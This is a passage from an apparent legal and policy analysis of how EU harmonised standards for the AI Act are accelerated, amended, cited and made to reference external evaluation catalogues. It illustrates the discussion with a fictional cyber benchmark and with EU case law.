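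These documents are therefore more useful as preparation for an amendment. Evaluators could try out a new cyber test under a workshop agreement, and JTC 21 could later add it to the harmonised standard by amendment. Drafting would then take less time because the committee would start with a method that evaluators had already used.

### The exceptional measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the ordinary procedure for AI standards. Their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted a package of measures to make the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary.

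As one measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then send each draft to the responsible working group for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

The other measure allows CEN and CENELEC to publish the standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. JTC 21 starts work on the next version immediately after publication and deals with the enquiry comments there.

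ISO also lets a committee skip its final vote if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry. The October package meets the same condition by postponing the changes. This saves the eight weeks of the vote and, more importantly, the months that a committee usually spends on comments, but it leaves the first edition with faults that people have already pointed out.

This can be awkward for a provider, which has to build its procedures around a text that the committee is already revising. If the Commission cites the first edition, the provider has the presumption of conformity, but an authority could try to rebut it by pointing to unresolved enquiry comments as evidence that the standard was inadequate. On the other hand, the revision starts on the day of publication, so there is no wait for a periodic review.

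By early December 2026, the package had produced modest results. EN 18286 came out in the third quarter of 2026, within the period when JTC 21's secretariat had expected to deliver the first standards. An undated list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, shows EN 18286 as finished, but the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development. Some of these drafts may have advanced since the list was made.

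EN 18286 is also weak evidence for the small drafting group. Its enquiry opened two weeks after the boards met, so it was probably not among the six delayed drafts. It is also unclear whether it benefited from the shorter ending, because a 12-week enquiry would have closed in late January, about five months before approval, leaving enough time for comment handling and a formal vote. EN 18286 is therefore doubtful proof that the package works.

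### Speed and participation

The main objection to such shortcuts is that they reduce the influence of people outside the industry. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, accepts that standards should arrive on time but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. This position concerns the planned reform of that regulation, not the proposals for a faster system that the Commission presented in October 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

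The objection applies well to the October package. "Already-active" experts are people whose employers or funders can pay for regular participation. If JTC 21 defers enquiry comments to the next version, a consumer group that finds a serious fault can no longer have it corrected before publication. It can try to persuade national bodies to vote against the whole draft, but ANEC notes that consumers and other public interests have limited representation in many national committees.

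CEN-CENELEC reply that the drafting group only consolidates the text and that the process remains open. The working groups see each draft before the enquiry, which is open to all national members and stakeholders. The two organisations add that JTC 21 has had the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, including small companies, academics and civil society. They made the decision in consultation with the organisations that receive EU funding to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

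Some of these organisations have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

Figures on who participates in JTC 21 differ. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society, according to questions that the European Commission (2025) answered in writing. The Commission later cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The categories may explain part of the difference, because a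 self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one survey and as an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's membership list does not give the experts' employers.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about this lack of information. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that AI standards involve broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also doubted the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the process or its outcome. The EU's Court of Justice had held that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

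In its reply, the European Commission accepted that duty but defended the confidentiality of the drafting. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating organisations, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It added that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the drafting, since these would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge.

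The point about conflicts of interest is convincing, but it does not justify hiding participants' interests. A committee can admit an engineer from an AI company and still publish the company's name. Drafts have no legal effect, but outsiders can only influence a text before it is final. This matters even more if CEN and CENELEC publish the enquiry draft unchanged.

The inquiry's remaining questions were about the agendas, minutes and composition of JTC 21. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had required public access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness.

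In her decision of 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, a request the European Ombudsman announced on 27 November. The decision leaves the procedure legally intact, and any change to the confidentiality rules depends on the Commission and the standards bodies.

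Faster work need not reduce participation. According to the Commission's reply, long procedures and their cost are among the main difficulties for public-interest organisations. A consumer group can read a two-page amendment on cyber tests more easily than it can follow a new edition for three years. It would need to know who wrote the amendment, receive a list of all material changes and get an answer to its comments before publication, but none of this requires a long drafting period.

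### The cyberattack clause, month by month

Suppose that the harmonised standard contains the cyberattack clause with the named test. On the day the Commission cites the standard, evaluators document that leading models solve almost all of CyberChain-100. Another organisation has developed CyberChain-200, an equally fictional set of harder exercises. The necessary amendment would be short:

> In Clause 7.3, replace "CyberChain-100, version 1.0" with "CyberChain-200, version 1.0", and replace "50 or more of the 100 tasks" with "60 or more of the 200 tasks".

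The table below estimates how many months providers would wait before they could rely on the new test. The times for the last two stages are those for EN 18286, rounded up. The proposal and drafting times are assumptions, and the wait for the review allows for the three months between publication and citation.

| Stage | Five-year review | Two-year review | Immediate amendment | Immediate amendment, text prepared |
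|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for review | 57 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposal and decision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drafting | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Enquiry to approval | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Approval to citation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **84** | **48** | **27** | **18** |

Moving from a five-year to a two-year review saves three years if the committee does nothing before the review. But an alert committee would start an amendment immediately, so the review date would make no difference. After that, the largest saving comes from preparing the replacement in advance, for example through a workshop agreement. Publishing directly after a positive enquiry, as the October package allows, could cut the total time from 18 to about 14 months.

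Even 14 months is long compared with the useful life of a benchmark. At the doubling time Trout and colleagues report, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows more than twentyfold in 18 months. Models could saturate CyberChain-200 by the time the Commission cites the amendment. To avoid this, the committee would have to choose a test that looks far too hard when drafting begins, but a test that every model fails is also uninformative.

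If the clause set criteria for the test rather than naming one, the committee would need an amendment only if the criteria proved wrong, for instance because 100 tasks were too few to separate the leading models. Such changes should be rarer, and a procedure of 18 to 27 months suits them better. Amendments therefore work reasonably well for evaluation methods and risk categories, but poorly for named tests and the limits that depend on them.

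Amendments provide good legal certainty because each has a number and a publication date. A provider can therefore establish years later whether Clause 7.3 required CyberChain-100 or CyberChain-200 on the day it released a model. A corrigendum provides less certainty if it changes the meaning of a clause that providers have already applied.

The presumption of conformity extends to CyberChain-200 only once the Commission cites the amendment, not when CEN and CENELEC publish it.

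CEN and CENELEC also cannot decide when the presumption of conformity under the old standard ends. The date they set when they publish a revised standard is the deadline for national bodies to withdraw conflicting national standards. Only the Commission can decide when the presumption ends, so a provider halfway through a three-month evaluation using the old test should check the citation decision.

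JTC 21 and the national bodies that vote on its draft still control the content. For a change as small as the one to Clause 7.3, JTC 21 could reasonably use a small drafting group, as long as it names the members and their employers and answers the enquiry comments before the new test takes effect.

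## Getting a revised edition cited and managing the changeover

When CEN and CENELEC publish the amendment that replaces CyberChain-100 with CyberChain-200, providers can run the harder test the same day, but only the old text gives a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the amendment. The same applies to a complete new edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Harmonized European standards* (2021), a set of answers to questions from standards writers, explains that a company may follow an edition the Commission has not cited, but must then prove for itself that it meets the law.

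The Commission checks every new edition and every amendment before citing it because, if publication were enough, the members of a private association could vote to change what public authorities have to accept.

### What the Commission checks

The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) divides the check into three steps. Officials first check formalities, such as whether the standardisation request covers the standard, whether the drafting was inclusive and whether anyone has objected formally. For a revised edition, they also check that the text clearly indicates the significant changes. They then use the mapping annex to identify which legal requirements the standard aims to cover and which clauses support them. Finally, they assess whether those clauses satisfy the requirements, taking into account the law, the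 request and the state of the art.

Before citing a standard, the Commission looks for "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". It can cite the standard, refuse to cite it, or cite it with a notice that limits which legal requirements the presumption covers. After a refusal on substance, CEN and CENELEC have to amend the text before the Commission will assess it again. Officials compare the text with the state of the art before citation, so this check cannot catch a test that goes out of date afterwards.

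Much of the assessment takes place during drafting. Since April 2018, the Commission has used independent experts hired through a contractor, known as HAS consultants, to assess drafts of harmonised standards. They may explain their findings to a committee but may not help write the text. Commission officials reviewed the AI Act drafts themselves in February 2025, so a standard for frontier models might go through a variant of this procedure.

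ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request* lists the consultants' criteria. A revision has to cover at least the same risks as the previous edition and mitigate them at least as well, unless the committee can justify the difference. The CyberChain amendment changes the limit from 50 of 100 tasks to 60 of 200. A model that solves 55 tasks in the old benchmark and 40 in the new one would need safeguards under the old text but not under the new text, so the committee would have to justify the change.

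Other criteria favour named tests over open wording, because the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A clause that only forbids "significant help" to attackers would probably fail. The version that sets criteria for choosing a test could also fail, because it lets each provider set the score that triggers safeguards. A committee could reduce that risk by fixing how to derive the score, for instance as half the number of tasks that a professional security tester solves in a week. Otherwise, the assessment pushes committees towards clauses that name specific tests, which go out of date fastest.

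### Outcomes and delays

An assessment has three possible outcomes, as CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes them:

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual consequence if the Commission agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The consultant reports no critical findings | Citation without a notice |
| Conditional compliance | The only problem is the dates of references to linked standards | Citation without a notice once the committee has corrected the dates |
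| Lack of compliance | The text needs changes, from a corrected annex to substantial redrafting | No citation until the text changes, or sometimes citation with a notice |

The Commission can still refuse to cite a standard that the consultant found compliant, but it has to give CEN and CENELEC its reasons.

The procedure requires an assessment before the public enquiry, another during it and a third before the formal vote. Before the first and third, the standards bodies' management centre takes up to 15 working days to check the draft, and the committee has four weeks to respond. The consultant's assessment normally takes 35 days, or longer around August and December, so the first and third rounds take about 12 weeks each. A two-page amendment follows the same process, so the first round could use up almost all of the three months that the fastest amendment timetable allows for drafting.

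A finding of lack of compliance suspends the start of the formal vote but does not hold up the enquiry. The committee can challenge the finding, and the contractor then has 21 days to reply. The vote goes ahead if the committee can fix the text within seven weeks. Otherwise, the committee usually has to wait for another 35-day assessment, which brings the delay to at least 12 weeks.

If the committee cannot resolve the problem, CENELEC can abandon the standard or publish it without a link to the law. The previous edition then normally stays cited, so both editions exist but only the older one gives a presumption of conformity.

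Evidence on how often drafts fail is mostly anecdotal. One participant in the 2021 question session wrote that their committee regularly received negative assessments because of undated references. Delays are better documented. By December 2021 the European Commission had reduced its backlog of unprocessed standards to two dating from 2018 and five from 2019, according to its *REFIT Scoreboard*, but these had waited two years or more.

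A later evaluation found that a harmonised standard takes about six years to develop on average, of which drafting and consensus-building typically take three (Product Compliance Institute, *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy*, 2025). EN 18286 was much faster, taking 41 months in total and only 11 weeks from publication to citation. But it was the first AI Act standard and the Commission badly needed it, so a routine amendment may not get the same attention.

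In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that aims to cut the average standard-setting time to four years. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines and allow interim outputs to support conformity. Depending on the final wording, the provision on interim outputs could give some legal value to a text still awaiting citation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) shows that small-business groups were still asking for changes in early December.

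### James Elliott and the demand for fixed content

The legal basis for the Commission's caution comes from a dispute about building stone. After the construction company James Elliott finished a youth centre in Dublin, cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The company spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier of the stone beneath the floors. The stone contained the mineral pyrite, and the Irish courts had to decide whether it met a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had jurisdiction to interpret such a standard.

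In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", because its provisions determine whether a product has the presumption of conformity. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has legal effects only once the Commission has published a reference to it.

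The Court also held that the Irish courts did not have to apply the presumption when deciding whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract, because the presumption's purpose is to let products circulate freely in the EU. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that follows a cited standard is probably protected against the AI Office but not against a customer who sues over a defective service.

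Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the words "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that they concern only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. Even on that reading, the decision to cite a standard is an act of an EU institution, and companies can ask the EU courts to annul it. The Commission therefore needs to know exactly what it is citing. If a clause could change after citation, the presumption would attach to content the Commission had never assessed. This is the main reason for the Commission's rule that references to other documents should be dated.

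The James Elliott judgment probably reinforced a policy on fixed content that the Commission already had. The dates only partly support the common view that the judgment made the Commission stricter. The Commission's 2016 procedure, dated 20 days after the judgment, already treats undated references as a problem and relies on 2015 guidance on this point. The consultants started work later, in April 2018. In the 2021 session, a participant who had worked on a series of standards since 2013 blamed a failed assessment on rules that had changed during drafting, and CEN-CENELEC accepted that this could happen in some sectors.

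### Global Garden and the overlap between editions

The second important case concerns an electric lawnmower that Global Garden Products, an Italian manufacturer, built to the 2006 edition of a safety standard. That edition set no exact distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing, but the 2010 edition required 120 mm. After a laboratory measured 87 mm on a mower made in 2013, the Latvian authorities moved to prohibit its sale, and the Commission declared their measure justified. The company then challenged the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court.

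The outcome depended on which edition gave the presumption of conformity at the time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2007 | The Commission first cites the 2006 edition, under the old Machinery Directive |
| 29 December 2009 | A new Machinery Directive replaces the old one |
| 8 April 2011 | The Commission first cites the 2010 edition and gives no end date for the 2006 edition |
| 3 September 2012 | The company declares that the mower conforms, on the basis of the 2006 edition |
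| 31 August 2013 | The company stops making the mower |
| 1 September 2013 | The standards body CENELEC's withdrawal date for the 2006 edition |

The Commission argued that the 2006 edition had never given a presumption under the new directive. The General Court disagreed in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017). It treated a citation as a measure of general application, which does not lapse merely because the Commission cites a newer edition. People must be able to foresee how such a measure applies, so legal certainty requires the Commission to publish when it ends. The Court therefore held that the mower had the presumption up to and including 31 August 2013 and annulled the Commission's decision. In a new decision, the European Commission (2018) accepted that Latvia's measure was not justified.

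CENELEC's date counted only because the Commission had adopted it. The Commission stated in a note in its list of references that the presumption under a superseded standard generally ends on the withdrawal date set by the standards body. If the Commission had published a different date, that date would have applied.

In this case the two editions overlapped for almost 29 months. The company argued that manufacturers need such a period to adapt their products and tools and to sell existing stock. A model provider has no stock to sell and mainly needs time to finish evaluations and set up the new test. A 29-month overlap would let providers rely on a saturated benchmark for longer than most benchmarks stay useful, so a few months would be more suitable.

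### A model released during the overlap

Suppose a harmonised standard for model providers has a 2027 edition that names CyberChain-100 and a 2029 edition that names CyberChain-200. A provider releases a model between the two relevant dates and later updates it.

| Date | Event | Edition that gives the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | CEN and CENELEC publish the 2029 edition | 2027 |
| 1 June 2029 | The Commission cites the 2029 edition and sets 1 December as the end date for the 2027 edition | Either |
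| 15 September 2029 | The provider releases its model after running CyberChain-100 | Either; the provider relies on 2027 |
| 1 December 2029 | The 2027 edition loses its effect | 2029 |
| 10 February 2030 | The provider releases an update that lets the model work with tools for much longer | 2029 |

If the AI Office examines the September release in 2031, it should judge the release by the 2027 edition. That follows from Global Garden, where the Court applied the edition that was valid while the company was making and selling the mower. The February update could make the model much better at cyberattacks, so the provider has to evaluate the model again, and CyberChain-100 no longer gives a presumption for the new evaluation.

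The difficult period is between December and February. A lawnmower sold in August 2013 leaves the manufacturer's hands, but a provider offers the same model to new customers every day, and its duties to assess and mitigate risk continue. Article 40 does not say whether the September evaluation still gives a presumption for a model that remains available, unchanged, after the old edition has ended. The Commission could settle this when it cites the new edition:

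> From 1 December 2029, the 2027 edition no longer confers a presumption of conformity. For a model released before that date, an evaluation completed under the 2027 edition still confers the presumption until the provider next has to evaluate the model, but no later than 1 June 2030.

This wording protects the September release without letting the provider postpone the new test indefinitely. Because the release date determines which test applies, a provider that runs CyberChain-100 in November but releases the model on 15 December would have to repeat the evaluation with CyberChain-200.

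### When the cited edition is out of date

Suppose instead that evaluators have documented that leading models solve almost every task in CyberChain-100, but no new edition is ready and the citation still stands. Global Garden strongly suggests that a provider who runs the benchmark keeps the presumption of conformity. In that judgment, the Court upheld the presumption under the 2006 edition, although the Latvian authorities had argued that the 2010 edition represented the "state of the art". This supports the view that a citation does not lapse when technology advances.

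Under the AI Act, an authority has an argument that was unavailable in the lawnmower case. The machinery rules required guards to be at an "adequate distance" from the danger zone, whereas Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art, so the AI Office could argue that a saturated benchmark no longer covers the duty. But the General Court has insisted that people be able to foresee the rules, so the provider has the better case, though no EU court has had to decide the point.

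An authority can still act against a provider that keeps the presumption, by rebutting it. The General Court said that Latvia and the Commission could have acted against a mower that met the 2006 edition if they had proved that it breached the legal safety requirements. They had shown only that it did not meet the 2010 edition. Likewise, the AI Office could not rebut the presumption merely by showing that a provider had not run CyberChain-200.

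The presumption of conformity may still be easier to rebut for AI models than for lawnmowers. In the lawnmower case, Latvia would have had to show that 87 mm was too close to the blade. Under Article 55, the quality of the test is part of the legal duty, so published scores showing that CyberChain-100 no longer separates the leading models are direct evidence of a breach. An outdated test therefore still gives a presumption of conformity, but a weak one. A cautious provider would run the cited test, add a harder one and keep the results of both, which costs more but leaves the authority with a weaker case.

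Under Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a Member State or the Parliament can also object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults the relevant committee or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the Commission has already cited the standard, national representatives vote on the draft decision. Article 11 sets no deadline.

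If only one clause is out of date, a restriction is better than a withdrawal. The Commission could keep the 2027 edition cited and add a notice:

> From 1 December 2029, this reference confers no presumption of conformity with Article 55(1)(a) as regards the testing of multi-step cyberattacks under Clause 7.3.

If the Commission published the notice in June, providers would keep the presumption for the other clauses and would have six months to find another way to show that their cyber evaluations are adequate. Restricting a citation is quicker than revising a standard because nobody has to agree on a replacement test, but this also means that providers and the AI Office have no agreed test until the next edition.

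### What frequent new editions would involve

CEN and CENELEC would find it difficult to avoid outdated citations by issuing a new edition every year, because the fixed steps alone take so long. The two rounds of checks and assessment take up to 24 weeks, the enquiry 12 and the formal vote eight. With the 11 weeks that EN 18286 needed between publication and citation, the total is up to 55 weeks, not counting the committee's work on drafting and comments. To publish every year, the committee would have to start each edition before the Commission had cited the previous one.

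Like amendments, yearly editions would let a provider establish which text applied on a given date. Since a later court ruling on public access, anyone can also ask the Commission for a copy of a harmonised standard. It had received about 350 requests by March 2025, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. However, if the Commission cites a new edition every June and keeps the previous one valid for another 18 months, three editions will be valid at once from June to December. The overlap should therefore be shorter than the interval between editions, and the provider should record which edition it used.

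Every edition would need its own citation, and each could receive a negative assessment. If an edition failed its assessment, providers would have to rely on one that the committee had already tried to replace. Protection after a change would depend on the end date in each citation decision. With yearly editions, the Commission would do well to adopt one standing rule for evaluations in progress instead of drafting a new one each time.

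Yearly editions would also give the Commission more influence over technical content, because each edition would give it a chance to refuse a test. It would need people who understand current AI evaluations well enough to use that power sensibly. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC wants a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment body within the Commission to replace the HAS consultants. Such a body could follow a benchmark from one edition to the next.

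## Referring to evaluation catalogues maintained outside the standard

A committee could keep benchmarks out of the standard to avoid issuing a new edition for each new benchmark. Clause 7.3 would require providers to run the current cyber test in an evaluation catalogue, a list of tests that another body maintains. When that body replaced CyberChain-100 with CyberChain-200, the requirement would change too, without an enquiry, a vote or a new citation. This would be difficult under EU practice, because the presumption of conformity would then depend on tests that the Commission had never assessed.

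### How a reference brings in another document

CEN's *Normative references* defines a normative reference as one that makes another document indispensable for applying the standard. Under CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, the committee has to word the reference so that some of the document's content becomes a requirement, for instance by using "shall". A document listed only in the bibliography adds no requirement.

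In its 2015 handbook on standardisation requests, the European Commission treats normative references as an integral part of a harmonised standard, even if it never requested the referenced documents. If Clause 7.3 requires a provider to run "CyberChain-100 as described in the catalogue", the catalogue's tasks, scoring rule and technical set-up all become conditions for the presumption of conformity.

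A dated reference covers only the edition cited, without later amendments, while an undated reference covers the latest edition with all its amendments. CEN accepts an undated reference only if it is to a complete document and the committee will be able to use every future version. A reference to a particular section or table must therefore be dated. A standard could not refer to "the current cyber test in Section 4 of the catalogue". To follow updates to that test, it would have to refer to the whole catalogue and accept any changes its maintainer later makes.

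Suppose a provider finishes its evaluation on 8 March, the catalogue's keeper replaces CyberChain-100 on 10 March, and the provider releases its model on 12 March. The provider has followed the standard if the reference to the catalogue is dated, but not if it is undated, and it may not know of the change. The Commission's handbook advises against undated references because users of the standard lose the presumption of conformity unless they adapt immediately, they cannot easily find out when a change applies, and there is no transition period, since the Commission takes no decision that could set one.

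The trade association Glass for Europe notes in *Dated references in harmonised standards* that national standardisation bodies have six months to publish a new European standard, and concludes that nobody can reasonably demand compliance before then. This is the glass industry's own reading, and it would not solve the timing problem for a catalogue on a website, which has no national publication to wait for.

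References can also form chains, since a document cited in a standard may cite others. Before citing a standard, the Commission follows the whole chain and checks each level for undated, withdrawn or unavailable documents. Chains in AI evaluation can be long. For example, a cyber test may need a particular testing program, a simulated network, files on another website and a second AI model to score the answers. If the developer withdraws the scoring model, nobody can repeat the test exactly, even if the standard gives the test's version and date.

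### Three existing catalogues

No catalogue yet exists for the AI Act, but several collections of AI evaluations show what a committee would be dealing with.

Inspect Evals is an open-source collection that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. It contains ready-to-run versions of many published evaluations, including Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from four competitions. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. They keep the collection in Git, a system that records every change and gives each version of the files a unique identifier. A standard could cite this identifier instead of a date to refer to one exact version. The identifier does not cover material that an evaluation downloads from elsewhere, unless the maintainers have also fixed the version of that material.

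MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, maintains the AILuminate benchmark. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons numbers its releases and published version 1.0 in December 2024. It gives developers one set of prompts for practice and keeps another secret for official tests, so that developers cannot train their models on the test prompts.

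Epoch AI's benchmarking hub publishes scores from selected benchmarks that Epoch runs on many models. Unlike a plain list of benchmarks, the hub shows which tests still distinguish between the leading models. But the scores depend partly on Epoch's choices, such as running only part of SWE-bench Verified.

| Catalogue | Keeper | What identifies a version | Main obstacle to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
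| Inspect Evals | Public institute and non-profit partners | Git identifier | Depends on outside files and software |
| AILuminate | Industry consortium | Release number | Prompts for official tests are secret |
| Epoch AI's hub | Research group | Benchmark name, set-up and date of the run | Keeper chooses tests and set-up for research, not compliance |

All three maintainers answer to their own funders, members or government. None has a duty to consult European providers before changing a test.

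### What the standards bodies allow

CEN and CENELEC set out their detailed rules in *Guidance on normative references in harmonized standards*, dated June 2022. References in clauses that support the presumption of conformity should in principle be dated, and a committee that wants an exception must justify it in detail. References to documents from outside the EN, ISO and IEC families need the Commission's agreement. The guidance excludes references to technical reports, which only provide information, and discourages references to technical specifications.

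No later edition seems to have replaced the guidance. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a set of training slides from January, still refers committees to it for the full rules. The slides are somewhat stricter on one point, listing both technical reports and technical specifications as unsuitable. If evaluators first published a cyber test as a technical specification, JTC 21 would therefore do better to copy the test into the harmonised standard than to refer to it.

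CENELEC's drafting rules from March 2024 allow an undated reference if the document has no bearing on the legal requirements, or if the committee has considered how changes to the document could affect compliance with them and can explain why this is acceptable. The first condition does not help with a cyber test meant to satisfy Article 55, since such a test bears on a legal requirement. The second might work for a document whose changes are predictable, such as a list of country codes, but it is hard to see how a committee could assess in advance the effect of replacing one benchmark with another.

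CEN sets further conditions for documents from outside the recognised organisations. The committee has to confirm that no suitable European or international standard exists and that copying the relevant text in full would be impractical. The document must be widely accepted, publicly available at least in English, and written according to recognised principles for writing standards. It must also be an adopted document "with an identified and dated issue", not a draft. A simple majority of the committee can approve the reference. If the document fails a condition or there is any doubt, CEN's Technical Board decides instead.

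These conditions date from 2013 and were not written with AI benchmarks in mind. They almost completely rule out an undated reference to an outside catalogue, because the reference has to name a dated issue. AILuminate's official test would also fail the condition on public availability. Inspect Evals is easy to obtain, but its maintainers would have to show that accepting contributions to a software project counts as a recognised process for writing standards.

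When a committee adopts an ISO standard, it can use a table in the European annex to add dates to references that ISO left undated, or to correct references to withdrawn documents (CEN, 2024). CEN does not allow this table in standards that it writes itself, so the table would help only if JTC 21 adopted an international standard on model evaluation.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would allow greater use of external technical specifications "under defined conditions and safeguards", as EUbusiness reported, and would let other standards organisations contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which has long campaigned for such changes. Parliament and Council still have to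 agree on the text, and greater use of external specifications would not necessarily mean undated references to them.

### The cost of dating: laminated glass

Glass for buildings shows what can happen when a committee follows the rule on dates. EN 14449:2005 is the harmonised standard for laminated glass, panes bonded together with a plastic layer. For the tests, it refers to the 1998 versions of parts 1 to 6 of EN ISO 12543. The standards bodies published revisions of all six parts in 2011. According to Glass for Europe, manufacturers still could not base their CE marking on them, because no revised EN 14449 had been published and cited. Market surveillance authorities and customers could not require test reports under the 2011 texts either.

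The test methods were thus already seven years old when EN 14449 appeared, and they stayed in force after experts had replaced them. Other standards for construction products were also delayed. NB-CPR's *Dated and undated references to supporting standards* (2022), a position paper from the organisations that assess these products, describes the citation of revised standards as deadlocked for years. Many harmonised standards dated from the 2000s.

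Glass manufacturers nevertheless chose dated references. Under a dated reference, a new test method becomes compulsory only after the Commission cites the new harmonised standard and a changeover period, usually a year, ends. This gives manufacturers time to repeat tests and prepare new declarations. Glass for Europe warns that undated references, which the sector also uses in places, can create problems when manufacturers have to redo tests or calculations.

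This may be a reasonable trade-off for glass, because old durability tests still show whether the panes come apart, but a cyber benchmark that every leading model has solved shows much less. The law also differs somewhat, because harmonised standards are compulsory for construction products, while an AI provider may use a newer test if it gives up the presumption of conformity.

### Whether a catalogue's keeper may change the rule

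The main constitutional objection to undated references goes back to *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal through a levy on steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the decision setting the amount it had to pay, and the Court of Justice annulled that decision.

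The Court held that an institution cannot delegate wider powers than it has itself, or exempt the body receiving them from duties that would bind the institution, such as giving reasons. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion, since that would shift responsibility for policy choices to a body the Treaty gave no such role.

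If a cited standard contains an undated reference to a catalogue, each new release of the catalogue changes what authorities must accept as a starting point. Choosing a cyber test involves judging which capabilities are dangerous, so whoever maintains the catalogue would exercise discretion that neither the legislator nor the Commission had given them.

An undated reference removes the Commission's check before citation for the part of the text most likely to change, and that check is the best answer to the claim that the Commission has given away power to CEN and CENELEC. One can argue that an undated reference delegates nothing, because following a standard is voluntary, authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity, and the catalogue's keeper takes no decision about any particular provider. This argument has some force, and the Court has never struck down a harmonised standard on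 the basis of *Meroni*. But since *James Elliott*, it has been difficult to treat cited standards as purely private documents.

The Court relaxed its position somewhat in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the short-selling case. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) when financial stability was under threat. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation set conditions for its use, required ESMA to consult others and made its measures temporary. It also accepted that an agency could adopt measures of general application.

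The ESMA judgment gives limited support for relying on a catalogue kept by an outside body. ESMA is an agency that the EU legislator created, and the EU courts can review its acts. The Court used these features to distinguish ESMA from the private bodies in *Meroni*, and MLCommons, Epoch AI or a British government institute would lack them. The judgment is more useful for designing the outside body's role, since a body that only records facts, such as a model's score or release date, has far less discretion than one that decides which test is good enough.

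### Access to the text

People also need to be able to read the rules that affect them. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, wanted the authorities to test cigarettes differently. The EU's tobacco directive set maximum emissions of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and required measurement by ISO methods. The foundation argued that smokers' fingers and lips cover small holes in the filter that stay open in the test machine, so smokers inhale more than the machine measures. The ISO standards were available only for a fee, and the EU had not published them in the Official Journal.

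In its 2022 judgment on the case, the Court of Justice accepted that a directive may refer to ISO standards without reproducing them. It held that such standards bind the public in general only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. Unpublished standards can still bind cigarette manufacturers, because companies can obtain the official text through national standardisation bodies. By analogy, a model provider could hardly object to being bound by a catalogue that it can download. A hospital or consumer group harmed by a model would have a stronger objection if it could not see the test.

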